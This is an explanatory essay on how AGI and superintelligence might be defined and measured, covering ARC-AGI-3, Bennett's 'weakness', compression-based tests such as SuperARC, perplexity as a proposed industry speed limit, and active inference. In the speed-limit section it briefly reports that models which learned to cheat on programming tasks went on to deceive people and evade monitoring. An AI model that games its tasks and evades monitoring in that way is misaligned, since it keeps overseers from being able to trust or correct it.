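OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, because nobody yet knew how robust the ability was or much about how the system worked. Chollet's formula supports the same conclusion for a different reason. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, a reasonable substitute for experience, but it doesn't measure priors. Suppose two agents each finish a game in 50 moves, one by working out the rules and the other after training on thousands of similar games. They would get the same ARC-AGI-3 score, but the formula would rank the first far higher. In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, a rule that would exclude every large language model if applied strictly.

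The definition also covers *any* skill that people can acquire, and a finite set of games tests only a sample of those skills. A machine that learns the games much more slowly than people do is not an AGI by this definition, but one that learns them faster may still learn other skills slowly. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" that needs new tests as AI improves. On this view, AGI arrives when designers can no longer invent a task that people learn more efficiently than AI does. Designers might struggle to tell whether they had reached that point or had just run out of ideas, and thinking of new games was already often the hardest part of making ARC-AGI-3.

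No one has established what the score predicts, either. Chollet expected that a human-level ARC solver could do a wide range of tasks that people do, though he called this "highly speculative" and compared it with earlier hopes that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, but completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The comparison isn't decisive, because those projects need professional knowledge as well as quick learning, but a system that could acquire any skill as efficiently as a person ought to be able to learn the software they require.

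So the results are evidence against using ARC-AGI-3 as a substitute for the definition, but they don't refute the definition. They leave the definition without a test that current systems fail, at least in the adapted setup.

### Adaptation with limited resources

ARC-AGI-3's scoring also does not count how much computing an agent does between moves, so an agent could reason for a week before pressing a key without lowering its score. Chollet's formula omits computation too, although he suggests that others could add terms for computation, time and energy.

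The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, as Bennett (2025) reports in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*. Wang designed the NARS system on the assumption that it would never have enough knowledge or computing power. It draws tentative conclusions from incomplete evidence and revises them as more arrives.

This definition excludes a pocket calculator, which doesn't adapt, and AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. That seems right for a concept meant to describe brains and real machines, which have to decide before they have considered everything. But the definition gives no scale. A worm adapts with very limited resources, and the definition doesn't show how far it falls below a person or where general intelligence begins.

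### Software and the body that runs it

Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, thinks that Chollet, Legg and Hutter all make a deeper mistake by attributing intelligence to software, which does nothing until hardware interprets it. Suppose a program sends a signal whenever a robot's left sensor detects light. The robot turns towards the light if the signal drives the right wheel, but away from it if the signal drives the left. The program is the same in both cases, so it makes no sense to ask whether the program alone is good at finding light.

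*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) calls this mistake computational dualism, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances that interact through the pineal gland. In Bennett's analogy, the reference machine plays the gland's role in AI. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's optimality depends on this machine, which Bennett considers a symptom of the mistake.

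The argument shows that any claim about a program's behaviour has to name what runs the program, but such a claim can still be objective. For example, people can check the claim "This program sorts any list on a computer that follows the language standard". Bennett needs a measure that works without an arbitrary choice of interpreter, and he proposes one called weakness.

### The weakest hypothesis

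Bennett starts with the possible states of the world. A fact is the set of states in which it is true. A vocabulary is a finite list of facts that a particular body can distinguish or bring about, and a statement is any group of these facts that can be true together. A completion of a statement keeps all its facts and may add more. The weakness of a statement is the number of its completions, so a weaker statement can be extended in more ways.

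For example, a café's drinks machine has learned that only tea is acceptable on Monday and Tuesday. It knows nothing about Wednesday, and the only other drink is coffee. Let the vocabulary consist of prohibitions such as "no coffee on Wednesday", with at least one drink always allowed each day. Two hypotheses fit the evidence:

- **Always tea.** This prohibits coffee on all three days. Nothing more can be added without leaving a day with no drink, so its only completion is itself and its weakness is 1.
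- **Tea on Monday and Tuesday, either drink on Wednesday.** This can stay as it is, add a ban on coffee on Wednesday, or add a ban on tea on Wednesday, so its weakness is 3.

The first hypothesis, "always tea", is the shortest in English, so Occam's razor favours it when applied to the English versions. Bennett prefers the second, which is the weakest, on the principle that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". He also objects that length depends on notation. For example, when the hypotheses are written as lists of prohibitions, the first has three items and the second has two, so the second is shorter.

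*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026), which renames weakness "freedom", proves a theorem that supports this choice. Suppose Wednesday's customers will want tea, coffee or both, with equal probability. The weak hypothesis allows for all three cases, while "always tea" allows for only one. In general, the chance that a hypothesis allows for what people turn out to need is proportional to its weakness.

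Bennett acknowledges that the theorem never counts permitting too much as an error. If Wednesday's rule instead specifies exactly which drinks are acceptable, with the same three cases equally likely, each hypothesis is exactly right one time in three, so a weaker hypothesis has no advantage, much as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. A hypothesis that commits to little is useful when new demands only add to what a system must be able to do, but it doesn't predict much. Bennett's 2023 argument that weakness is the best guide also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, on the grounds that the environment does not favor any goal over another. Chollet, by contrast, concluded that the tasks that matter in this universe are far from evenly distributed.

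Experiments give weakness more support than this suggests. In tests on binary arithmetic, a program inferred rules from some of the examples and then had to apply them to the rest. Bennett's 2025 survey reports that choosing the weakest rule improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest. His original paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), reported 1.1 to 5 times the rate, which is an improvement of 10% to 400%. Choosing the weakest rule still did better by the smaller figures, but the advantage at the low end is slight, and the tests used toy problems.

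In 2026 Bennett also trained pools of small generative models and compared two ways of picking the best one. Picking by freedom beat picking by validation performance in 29 of 30 cases. However, the freedom method had access to unlabelled examples of the contexts in which the models would later be tested, which probably helped.

### Does the vocabulary bring the problem back?

A hypothesis's weakness is the number of its completions in a given vocabulary, so changing the vocabulary can change how hypotheses rank. Suppose the drinks machine now compares "tea on Wednesday" with "coffee on Wednesday", and both hypotheses still allow any tea on Monday and Tuesday. If a hypothesis allows *a* drinks on a given day, that day multiplies its weakness by 2^*a* − 1.

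| Drinks the vocabulary distinguishes | Weakness of "tea on Wednesday" | Weakness of "coffee on Wednesday" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green tea, black tea, coffee | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 |
| Tea, espresso, latte | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 |

Two machines with the same evidence about what customers want should bet differently if one can tell two teas apart and the other can tell two coffees apart. The first should bet on tea and the second on coffee. Similarly, changing the reference machine reversed the ranking of two agents. *Prime Successor Irreducibility* (2026) generalises weakness by weighting the distinctions that a hypothesis fails to make by their importance, which requires also choosing how important each distinction is.

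Bennett can reply that a body's vocabulary is not arbitrary. A robot's sensors and motors determine what the robot can distinguish, and engineers can inspect them, whereas nothing about an agent determines which reference machine to use. This makes a vocabulary a better basis than a reference machine for judging hypotheses within one body. It doesn't help much in comparing a person with a data centre, because they have different vocabularies and someone has to choose a common one.

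Bennett's proposed upper bound on intelligent behaviour avoids the choice of vocabulary by including every possible fact. For a given task, he looks for the vocabulary that allows the weakest correct policies, then takes the weakest of them. He defines a vocabulary's utility as the number of completions of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. Utility is highest when the vocabulary contains all facts, and the resulting policy has the best possible chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely.

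No real machine could reach this bound. A world with only ten states has 1,024 facts, of which 512 are true in any given state. Those 512 facts alone can be combined into 2^512 statements, a number with 155 digits. The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate state. Bennett leaves this open, so the bound is objective only if physics settles it.

Bennett concludes that AGI "will be safer, but more limited, than theorised". The claim about safety doesn't follow, because people are finite too, and a machine could be far below the bound and still far more intelligent than people.

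His definition of AGI is much less abstract. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more, and an AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to set its own priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. This is a recognisable goal, but most people would fail it. Like a standard of expert level on every task, the definition would disqualify a machine for one skill it could not learn, even if the machine surpassed every scientist at research.

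## Can prediction and compression serve as a test for superintelligence?

Nobody can compute the Legg-Hutter score or Chollet's formula, and Bennett's definition of AGI comes without a test. Measuring how well a model predicts text is much easier. Researchers give it text it hasn't seen and check how much probability it gave to each word that came next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large amount of data. If that's right, a score for prediction or compression might serve many of the purposes of a definition of superintelligence.

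### Why good predictions make small files

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the model gave a token probability *p*, a standard coding method can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, a quantity called the token's surprise. Better predictions therefore produce a smaller file, which a receiver with the same model can decode one token at a time.

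Compressors can also make predictions. Suppose a compression program stores a text in 100 bits if the last word is "tea" and in 103 bits if the last word is "gravel". If each bit saved counts as a doubling of the odds, the program predicts that "tea" is eight times as likely as "gravel".

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 8 therefore means 3 bits per token, the number needed to pick one of eight equally likely tokens. At that rate, 1,000 tokens of text would take 3,000 bits. Researchers often report the logarithm of the perplexity instead and call it the loss. A model's pretraining loss is its loss after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text.

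A model can have lower perplexity than another and still be wrong more often. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, so the answer it favours is always correct, and its perplexity is 1/0.6, or 1.67. The second is usually more confident, giving the correct answer 0.99 nine times in ten and 0.4 the tenth time. It is wrong a tenth of the time, but its perplexity is only 1.11. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off between confidence and accuracy. It also proves that if a certain kind of transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that the same model gets wrong despite very low perplexity.

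Perplexity also ignores the size of the model. Kolmogorov complexity counts everything needed to reproduce a text, including the model, so a 100-gigabyte model is no help in storing one book. Researchers have tried tests based on each measure.

### SuperARC

In *SuperARC* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a test for AGI and superintelligence based on Kolmogorov complexity. On their account, a system comprehends a sequence if it can find a short program that reproduces the sequence and predicts how it continues. They want a test that doesn't depend on human questions or human ideas of a good answer.

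Tests based on prediction and compression need an estimate of algorithmic complexity, since nobody can compute it exactly. The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) runs a huge number of very small programs and counts how often they output each short string. Strings with a larger share of the outputs tend to have shorter programs, and a string's complexity is roughly −log₂ of its share. For example, if 1 output in 1,024 is 0101, its complexity is about 10 bits, and if 1 in 4,096 is 0110, its complexity is about 12 bits.

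This only works for short strings, so the Block Decomposition Method (BDM) cuts a longer string into blocks. For each distinct block, it takes the complexity value from the CTM results and adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of times the block occurs. It then sums the results for all distinct blocks. Four copies of 0101 come to 10 + log₂ 4 = 12 bits. Two copies of 0101 and two of 0110 come to (10 + 1) + (12 + 1) = 24 bits.

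If the blocks don't overlap, their order doesn't affect the total, so BDM gives a regular alternation of blocks the same score as a shuffle of them. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that BDM may miss patterns that cross block boundaries, and that changing the block size can change which of two strings ranks as more complex. On long strings it behaves like entropy, so it would miss the short program behind the digits of π. The researchers reply that the language models mostly failed on short sequences, where the estimate works best.

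In the first experiments, three forecasting models predicted the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple structure, the best model was right 70% of the time, while the other two barely reached 50%, which is no better than chance. ChatGPT also wrote programs in seven programming languages to reproduce number sequences. The vast majority of its correct programs simply printed the sequence ChatGPT had been given.

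In the main test, each language model receives 100 short binary sequences and has to give a formula that reproduces each one. The answers fall into four classes, illustrated here with the sequence 0100100100.

| Class | Example of an answer | Most it can add to the score if every answer is of this class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract | Put a 1 wherever the position divided by 3 leaves 2 | 1 |
| Ordinal | Put a 1 at positions 2, 5 and 8 | 0.1 |
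| Print | Print 0100100100 | 0.01 |
| Incorrect | Anything that gives a different sequence | 0 |

The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that are abstract, ordinal and print. Each δ measures how well the answers of that class compress their sequences. To get it, the researchers divide the complexity of the sequence by the complexity of the formula, after rescaling both so that objects of different sizes are comparable. They then apply the function tanh, which squeezes any positive number into the range from 0 to 1, and take a kind of average over the answers.

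GPT-4.5 gave a correct ordinal answer for all 100 sequences, so ρ₂ was 1 and the other two shares were 0. Its δ₂ was 0.419, so its score was 0.419 × 1/10 ≈ 0.042, the best result of the 28 language models in the table.

| System | Abstract | Ordinal | Print | Incorrect | φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI and CTM/BDM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
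| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from AGI and that newer versions are often worse at algorithmic reasoning but better on tests designed around people. King's College London announced an earlier version of the work in *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), which quoted Marcus's view that the results showed language models "are not moving towards real intelligence".

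### The ideal row

The score of 1.000 in the top row was not measured. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that CTM/BDM "would achieve perfect scores in all categories" and that it excels "by design". Nobody can run AIXI. BDM also supplies the complexity values that determine every δ, so the top-scoring method is also used to calculate the scores.

Even a perfect system probably couldn't score 1.000. The tanh function reaches 0.9995, which rounds to 1.000, only when the sequence's rescaled complexity is more than four times the formula's. But a shortest program can't be compressed much, because the compressed version would be a shorter program, so its complexity is close to the maximum for its size. The sequence's complexity can't exceed the maximum either, so the ratio should be at most about 1, and tanh 1 is 0.76. GPT-4o mini, which copied out every sequence, had a δ₃ of 0.762. If the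 complexity estimates were accurate, the best possible program would get roughly the same credit for compression as a copy.

The weights also cause a problem for random sequences. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. For those strings, printing is the right answer by Kolmogorov complexity, but a record made up entirely of print answers can't score more than 0.01. No method can accurately predict the next toss of a fair coin, yet Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, who sort the binary sequences in their study into structured and random ones, claim that algorithmic information theory can predict a sequence accurately "regardless of the string's complexity".

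The zero scores are also suspicious. Fifteen of the 28 models, including GPT-5.2, got every sequence wrong, though a model that can write working software can presumably repeat a short string of digits. Perhaps the newer models tried to find real formulas and failed, or perhaps a single bare prompt didn't suit them. Either way, the test doesn't distinguish between fifteen quite different models. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't cover the systems that people called AGI in September 2026.

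The language models scored much better when the researchers added sequences of ordinary integers. The researchers attributed this to memory, since training data is full of famous sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers, and they ranked the models on binary sequences alone. This explanation is reasonable, but they could have tested it with newly invented integer sequences.

SuperARC does badly on Carnap's test of similarity. CTM relies on a stored table of short strings and the small programs that produce them, so a pocket calculator with that table in its memory would beat every language model. A definition of superintelligence ought to exclude such a device. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at the test while lacking common sense and goals. They present compression as necessary for comprehension, so a high score isn't enough to qualify a machine. A low score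 may not disqualify a machine either, because the researchers don't necessarily expect people to do well at such tasks.

### Twenty-six models and a counting rule

Two of the same researchers have since tested more directly whether language models predict the way algorithmic information theory recommends. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) generated streams of digits from a collection of 177,591 small programs. They then recorded the probability that each of 26 models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, gave to each next digit.

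Their benchmark is the Krichevsky-Trofimov code, or KT, which predicts the next digit only from how many times each digit has appeared, so it can't detect that a sequence alternates. With two possible digits, if *a* of the first *n* digits were ones, the probability KT assigns to the next digit being a one is (*a* + ½)/(*n* + 1). After 1, 1, 1, 0, that is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

Solomonoff induction is a weighted average of many programs' predictions, called a mixture, in which shorter programs get more weight. If a mixture gives KT a weight of 0.10, it assigns any sequence at least a tenth of the probability that KT does. A tenth of the probability corresponds to log₂ 10, or about 3.32, extra bits, so the mixture never needs more than about 3.32 bits beyond what KT needs, whether the sequence has 24 digits or 24 million. For example, if KT stores a sequence in 20 bits, the mixture needs at most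 about 23.32. It may need far fewer if another of its programs predicts the sequence much better.

None of the 26 models stayed within this limit. The results after 24 digits can also be read in terms of KT's weight, because a mixture would have a gap of *g* bits only if it gave KT a weight of no more than 2^(−*g*).

| Model | Bits behind KT | Largest weight on KT that would allow the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
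| Best | 4.5 | About 1 in 23 |
| Median | 36.5 | About 1 in 100 billion |
| Worst | 128 | About 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ |

Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept losing ground.

The figure of 3.32 comes entirely from the choice of 0.10, so missing it doesn't prove much. A mixture that gave KT a weight between 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192 would also settle 7 to 13 bits behind, and KT would have such a weight on some reference machines. The three best models could therefore be predicting roughly as a mixture would. The evidence is stronger against the models that keep falling further behind KT, because a mixture that gives KT a fixed weight can't fall behind it without limit, though 256 digits are too few to show that a gap will never stop growing.

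Encoding 24 digits by guessing blindly among the ten possible digits takes only about 80 bits, so a model that needed 128 bits more than KT did worse than blind guessing. It must have been confident in wrong digits or have expected something other than a digit, such as a comma or a word. Zenil and colleagues found that the models assigned probability to symbols that the programs never produce. A good learner should stop expecting those symbols after a few digits, so this is a real failure, but it may have little to do with finding patterns.

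Other researchers think language models approximate Solomonoff induction, and Zenil and colleagues wrote partly to answer them. Young and Witbrock propose treating transformers, the networks behind language models, as resource-limited approximations of Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei go further and argue that minimising the usual training loss approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs. A later version of their argument replaces that weighting with a computable substitute and assumes that the two are close, which is much of what they needed to show. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences produced by universal Turing machines.

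Differences in training data explain much of the disagreement. A network lowers its loss by matching the probabilities in its data. If the data comes from running random programs, the best possible predictor is a mixture of programs, and a large enough network should get close to it. For web pages, the best possible predictor matches the habits of the people who write them. Zenil and colleagues are right that the training objective doesn't produce Solomonoff induction by itself. Their measurements are evidence against Wan and Mei's claim about ordinary language models, and they somewhat weaken the case for the resemblance that Genewein and colleagues saw between predicting internet text and Solomonoff induction. They don't apply to networks trained the way Grau-Moya and colleagues trained theirs.

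They also have limited relevance to the most capable systems. Zenil and colleagues say that Fable and Astra are no longer purely statistical, because they also build and test explicit models such as programs. The researchers consider such systems better, though still limited, candidates.

### Perplexity as a limit on superintelligence

In November 2026, Pachocki asked AI companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing one.

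They suggested perplexity as the shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

A threshold defined relative to people also needs a way to place human ability on the scale, which perplexity doesn't provide. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains an earlier attempt to provide one, called the Direct Approach. Suppose a model's loss on human writing is 0.01 bits per token above the lowest that any predictor could achieve. A perfect judge reading human text then gains 0.01 bits of evidence per token that a person, not the model, wrote it. Odds of 100 to 1 take 6.6 bits of evidence, so the judge needs about 660 tokens. If the excess loss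 falls to 0.001 bits, the judge needs about 6,600. Lower loss therefore lets a model pass for human over longer texts.

Liu estimated that a model scaled up until it could write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Less than three years later, OpenAI's newest models were producing results on open mathematical problems, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Liu's estimate set a much harder target than doing research, since a machine can solve a problem without writing exactly as a mathematician would. The estimate also shows how hard it is to convert a model's loss into a level of ability. After seeing OpenAI's figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

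### What OpenAI's figures show

The scores OpenAI published for 13 of its models fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Stanciuc calls these perplexities, but perplexity can't be lower than 1, so they must be logarithms of perplexity. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. These numbers are low partly because the test text is code from OpenAI's codebase, which is presumably more predictable than prose.

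*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in perplexity. Anyone who judged OpenAI by perplexity alone would have thought it was making almost no progress in the years when it developed reasoning models.

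The sudden change of slope may be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would help them on a test made of code, and OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Suppose two models both compress a document to 750 bits, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 8, while the second has 3.75 bits per token and a perplexity of 13.5, even though they predict the document equally well. Companies could avoid this problem by reporting bits per character on a shared set of texts.

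### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss has a serious drawback as the basis for a limit, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards models for good results on tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

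In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026) illustrates the problem with figures from Kaplan's post. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 on the index between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss. Pretraining loss is therefore a very poor measure of how intelligent a finished system is.

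A speed limit can use any number that companies can't leave unchanged while their models improve at full speed, even if that number doesn't measure intelligence. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how well perplexity would work for this, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an Epoch AI capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models as a group. Freezing perplexity would therefore leave about 52% of the usual rate of progress, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code, which makes Ord's worry less pressing.

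Ivanov isn't sure that this would hold for the leading companies, especially under an actual limit, and there is good reason for doubt. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, so the other half of progress might speed up. That half could also be the more dangerous one. According to 极客慢生活, Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

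### Cheating and stockpiling

Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −log 0 is infinite, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite however capable it is. A developer could manipulate perplexity more subtly by making a model give a probability of 2^(−300) to one token in every hundred. This would add about 3 bits to the average loss per token and multiply the perplexity by about eight, but the model might still be just as useful.

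Outside auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cases where it isn't clear what counts as cheating. A company might have good reasons to change its tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change might happen to raise the model's perplexity.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods and save them up while the limit was in force. If someone then stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, AI abilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without the limit. Existing pretrained models may also already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build still more capable systems despite the limit. They would still support the proposal if a reasonable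 third party judged compliance, because they think almost any slowdown would help. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

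## How does active inference define intelligence?

Active inference is a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain. Like perplexity, which measures how much a fixed text surprises a model, it starts from surprise, but its agents can act to reduce that surprise. An animal that expects warmth and feels cold can revise its belief about where it is, or it can move. Friston and others have based a definition of intelligence on this idea, with stages that they match to AGI and ASI.

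### The free energy principle

A human body stays near 37°C in summer and winter, and dies if its temperature strays far from that for long. The free energy principle generalises from such cases to any system that persists. The system has to keep returning to a limited set of states, and one can describe this as keeping its observations unsurprising.

In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), the engineer Bert de Vries lists three assumptions behind the principle. First, the system and its surroundings change according to a rule plus random noise. Second, the probabilities of their states settle over time into a stable pattern, *p*. Third, a boundary called a Markov blanket separates the inside of the system from the outside. Under these assumptions, the system's internal states and actions tend to move towards more probable states, which have lower surprise, −ln *p*. For example,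 a body that is usually near 37°C and rarely at 39°C will tend to cool down from 39°C.

This is close to true by definition, because a system's probable states are the ones it keeps returning to. The principle alone therefore doesn't predict which states those will be.

The Markov blanket consists of the sensory states *y* and the control states *u*, which carry out actions. Once these are known, the internal states *s* and the external states *x* give no further information about each other:

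*p*(*x*, *s* | *y*, *u*) = *p*(*x* | *y*, *u*) *p*(*s* | *y*, *u*)

In a heating system, for example, the blanket might consist of an exact thermometer and the heater's switch. Someone who knows the thermometer's reading and the switch's position can't learn anything more about the room's temperature by opening the controller.

The theory also treats the internal states as a belief, *q*(*x*), about what is outside. De Vries points out that this interpretation is "not forced by the dynamics themselves". The equations describe how the states change with or without it.

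### A lizard that feels warm

A generative model gives the joint probability *p*(*x*, *y*) of each hidden cause *x* and observation *y*. Suppose a lizard's model assigns equal probability to being in sun or shade, and a probability of feeling warm of 0.9 in sun and 0.2 in shade. The overall probability of feeling warm is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, so the surprise of feeling warm is −ln 0.55, or about 0.598 nats.

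Computing surprise means adding up every possible cause. That is easy with two causes, but de Vries gives the example of a model with 80 parameters, each with ten possible values, which needs 10⁸⁰ terms. Active inference therefore minimises a more manageable quantity, the variational free energy:

*F* = Σ *q*(*x*) ln [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*, *y*)] = −ln *p*(*y*) + Σ *q*(*x*) ln [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x* | *y*)]

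The last sum measures how far the belief is from the correct one, *p*(*x* | *y*), and is never negative, so free energy is at least as large as surprise. If the lizard feels warm but leaves its belief at 50:50, its free energy is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.10), or about 0.857 nats. By Bayes's rule, the probability of sun is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Adopting that belief lowers free energy by 0.26 nats to 0.598 nats, which is the surprise.

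Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is the average log probability that the belief gives to the observation. Accuracy is negative here, so the table lists its absolute value as inaccuracy.

| Belief that it is sunny | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
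| 82% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

No belief can bring free energy below 0.598 nats, because that is the surprise of feeling warm. Only a different observation can change the surprise. A lizard that feels cold has a surprise of 0.80 nats and can reduce it to 0.60 by moving until it feels warm. The reduction is small because the model makes warmth only slightly more likely than cold. If the model instead gave a 90% probability to the lizard being in the sun, the same move would reduce the surprise from 1.77 nats to 0.19. Active inference represents preferences in this way, so a lizard that likes the sun has a model in which it expects to be there.

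To plan, an agent needs to compare observations that it hasn't made yet. It uses expected free energy, which for an action or plan *u* is

*G*(*u*) = Σ *q*(*x* | *u*) ln [*q*(*x* | *u*) / *p̂*(*x*)] + Σ *q*(*x* | *u*) *H*(*y* | *x*)

The first sum, called risk, is the difference between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers, *p̂*. The second, called ambiguity, is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. De Vries's full version also has terms for habits and for departures from what the agent has learned. The table uses the same lizard, with preferences of 90% for sun or 90% for shade.

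| Action | Chance of sun | Ambiguity | *G* if it prefers sun | *G* if it prefers shade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climb onto a rock | 80% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 1.72 |
| Stay under a log | 10% | 0.48 | 2.24 | 0.48 |

The lizard chooses the lower number, so one that prefers sun climbs the rock and one that prefers shade stays put.

The same formula can make an agent curious, because one can rewrite it as a sum of expected information gain and expected value. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes a simulated rat that explores a maze to find out what is there, even though it has no preference for any part of the maze. Without the drive for information, the rat would have no reason to move.

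### Evidence for one's own existence

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, all affiliated with the AI company VERSES, define intelligence in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2024) as "the capacity of systems to generate evidence for their own existence". "Evidence" here is the statistical term for *p*(*y*), the probability of a system's observations under its model, so the less surprising the observations, the higher the evidence. A lizard that expects to be in the sun and gets there has gathered evidence that it is the kind of creature its model describes.

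Friston and colleagues propose these stages of development:

| Stage | What the system does | Popular equivalent | Time frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S0, systemic | Learns outputs that score well on a fixed measure | Current AI | Already reached |
| S1, sentient | Updates beliefs and acts from both curiosity and preference | None given | 6 months |
| S2, sophisticated | Plans by asking what it would believe after acting | AGI | 1 year |
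| S3, sympathetic | Takes the perspective of people and other AI systems | None given | 2 years |
| S4, shared | Emerges from a network of S3 systems and their partners, including people | ASI, roughly | 8 years |

"Sentient" means only that a system responds to its senses, not that it is conscious.

In the last stage, Friston and colleagues expect superintelligence to emerge from many agents that exchange beliefs, not from a single machine as is usually imagined. They compare this to nature, where intelligent things tend to consist of smaller things that are also somewhat intelligent, as a brain consists of neurons.

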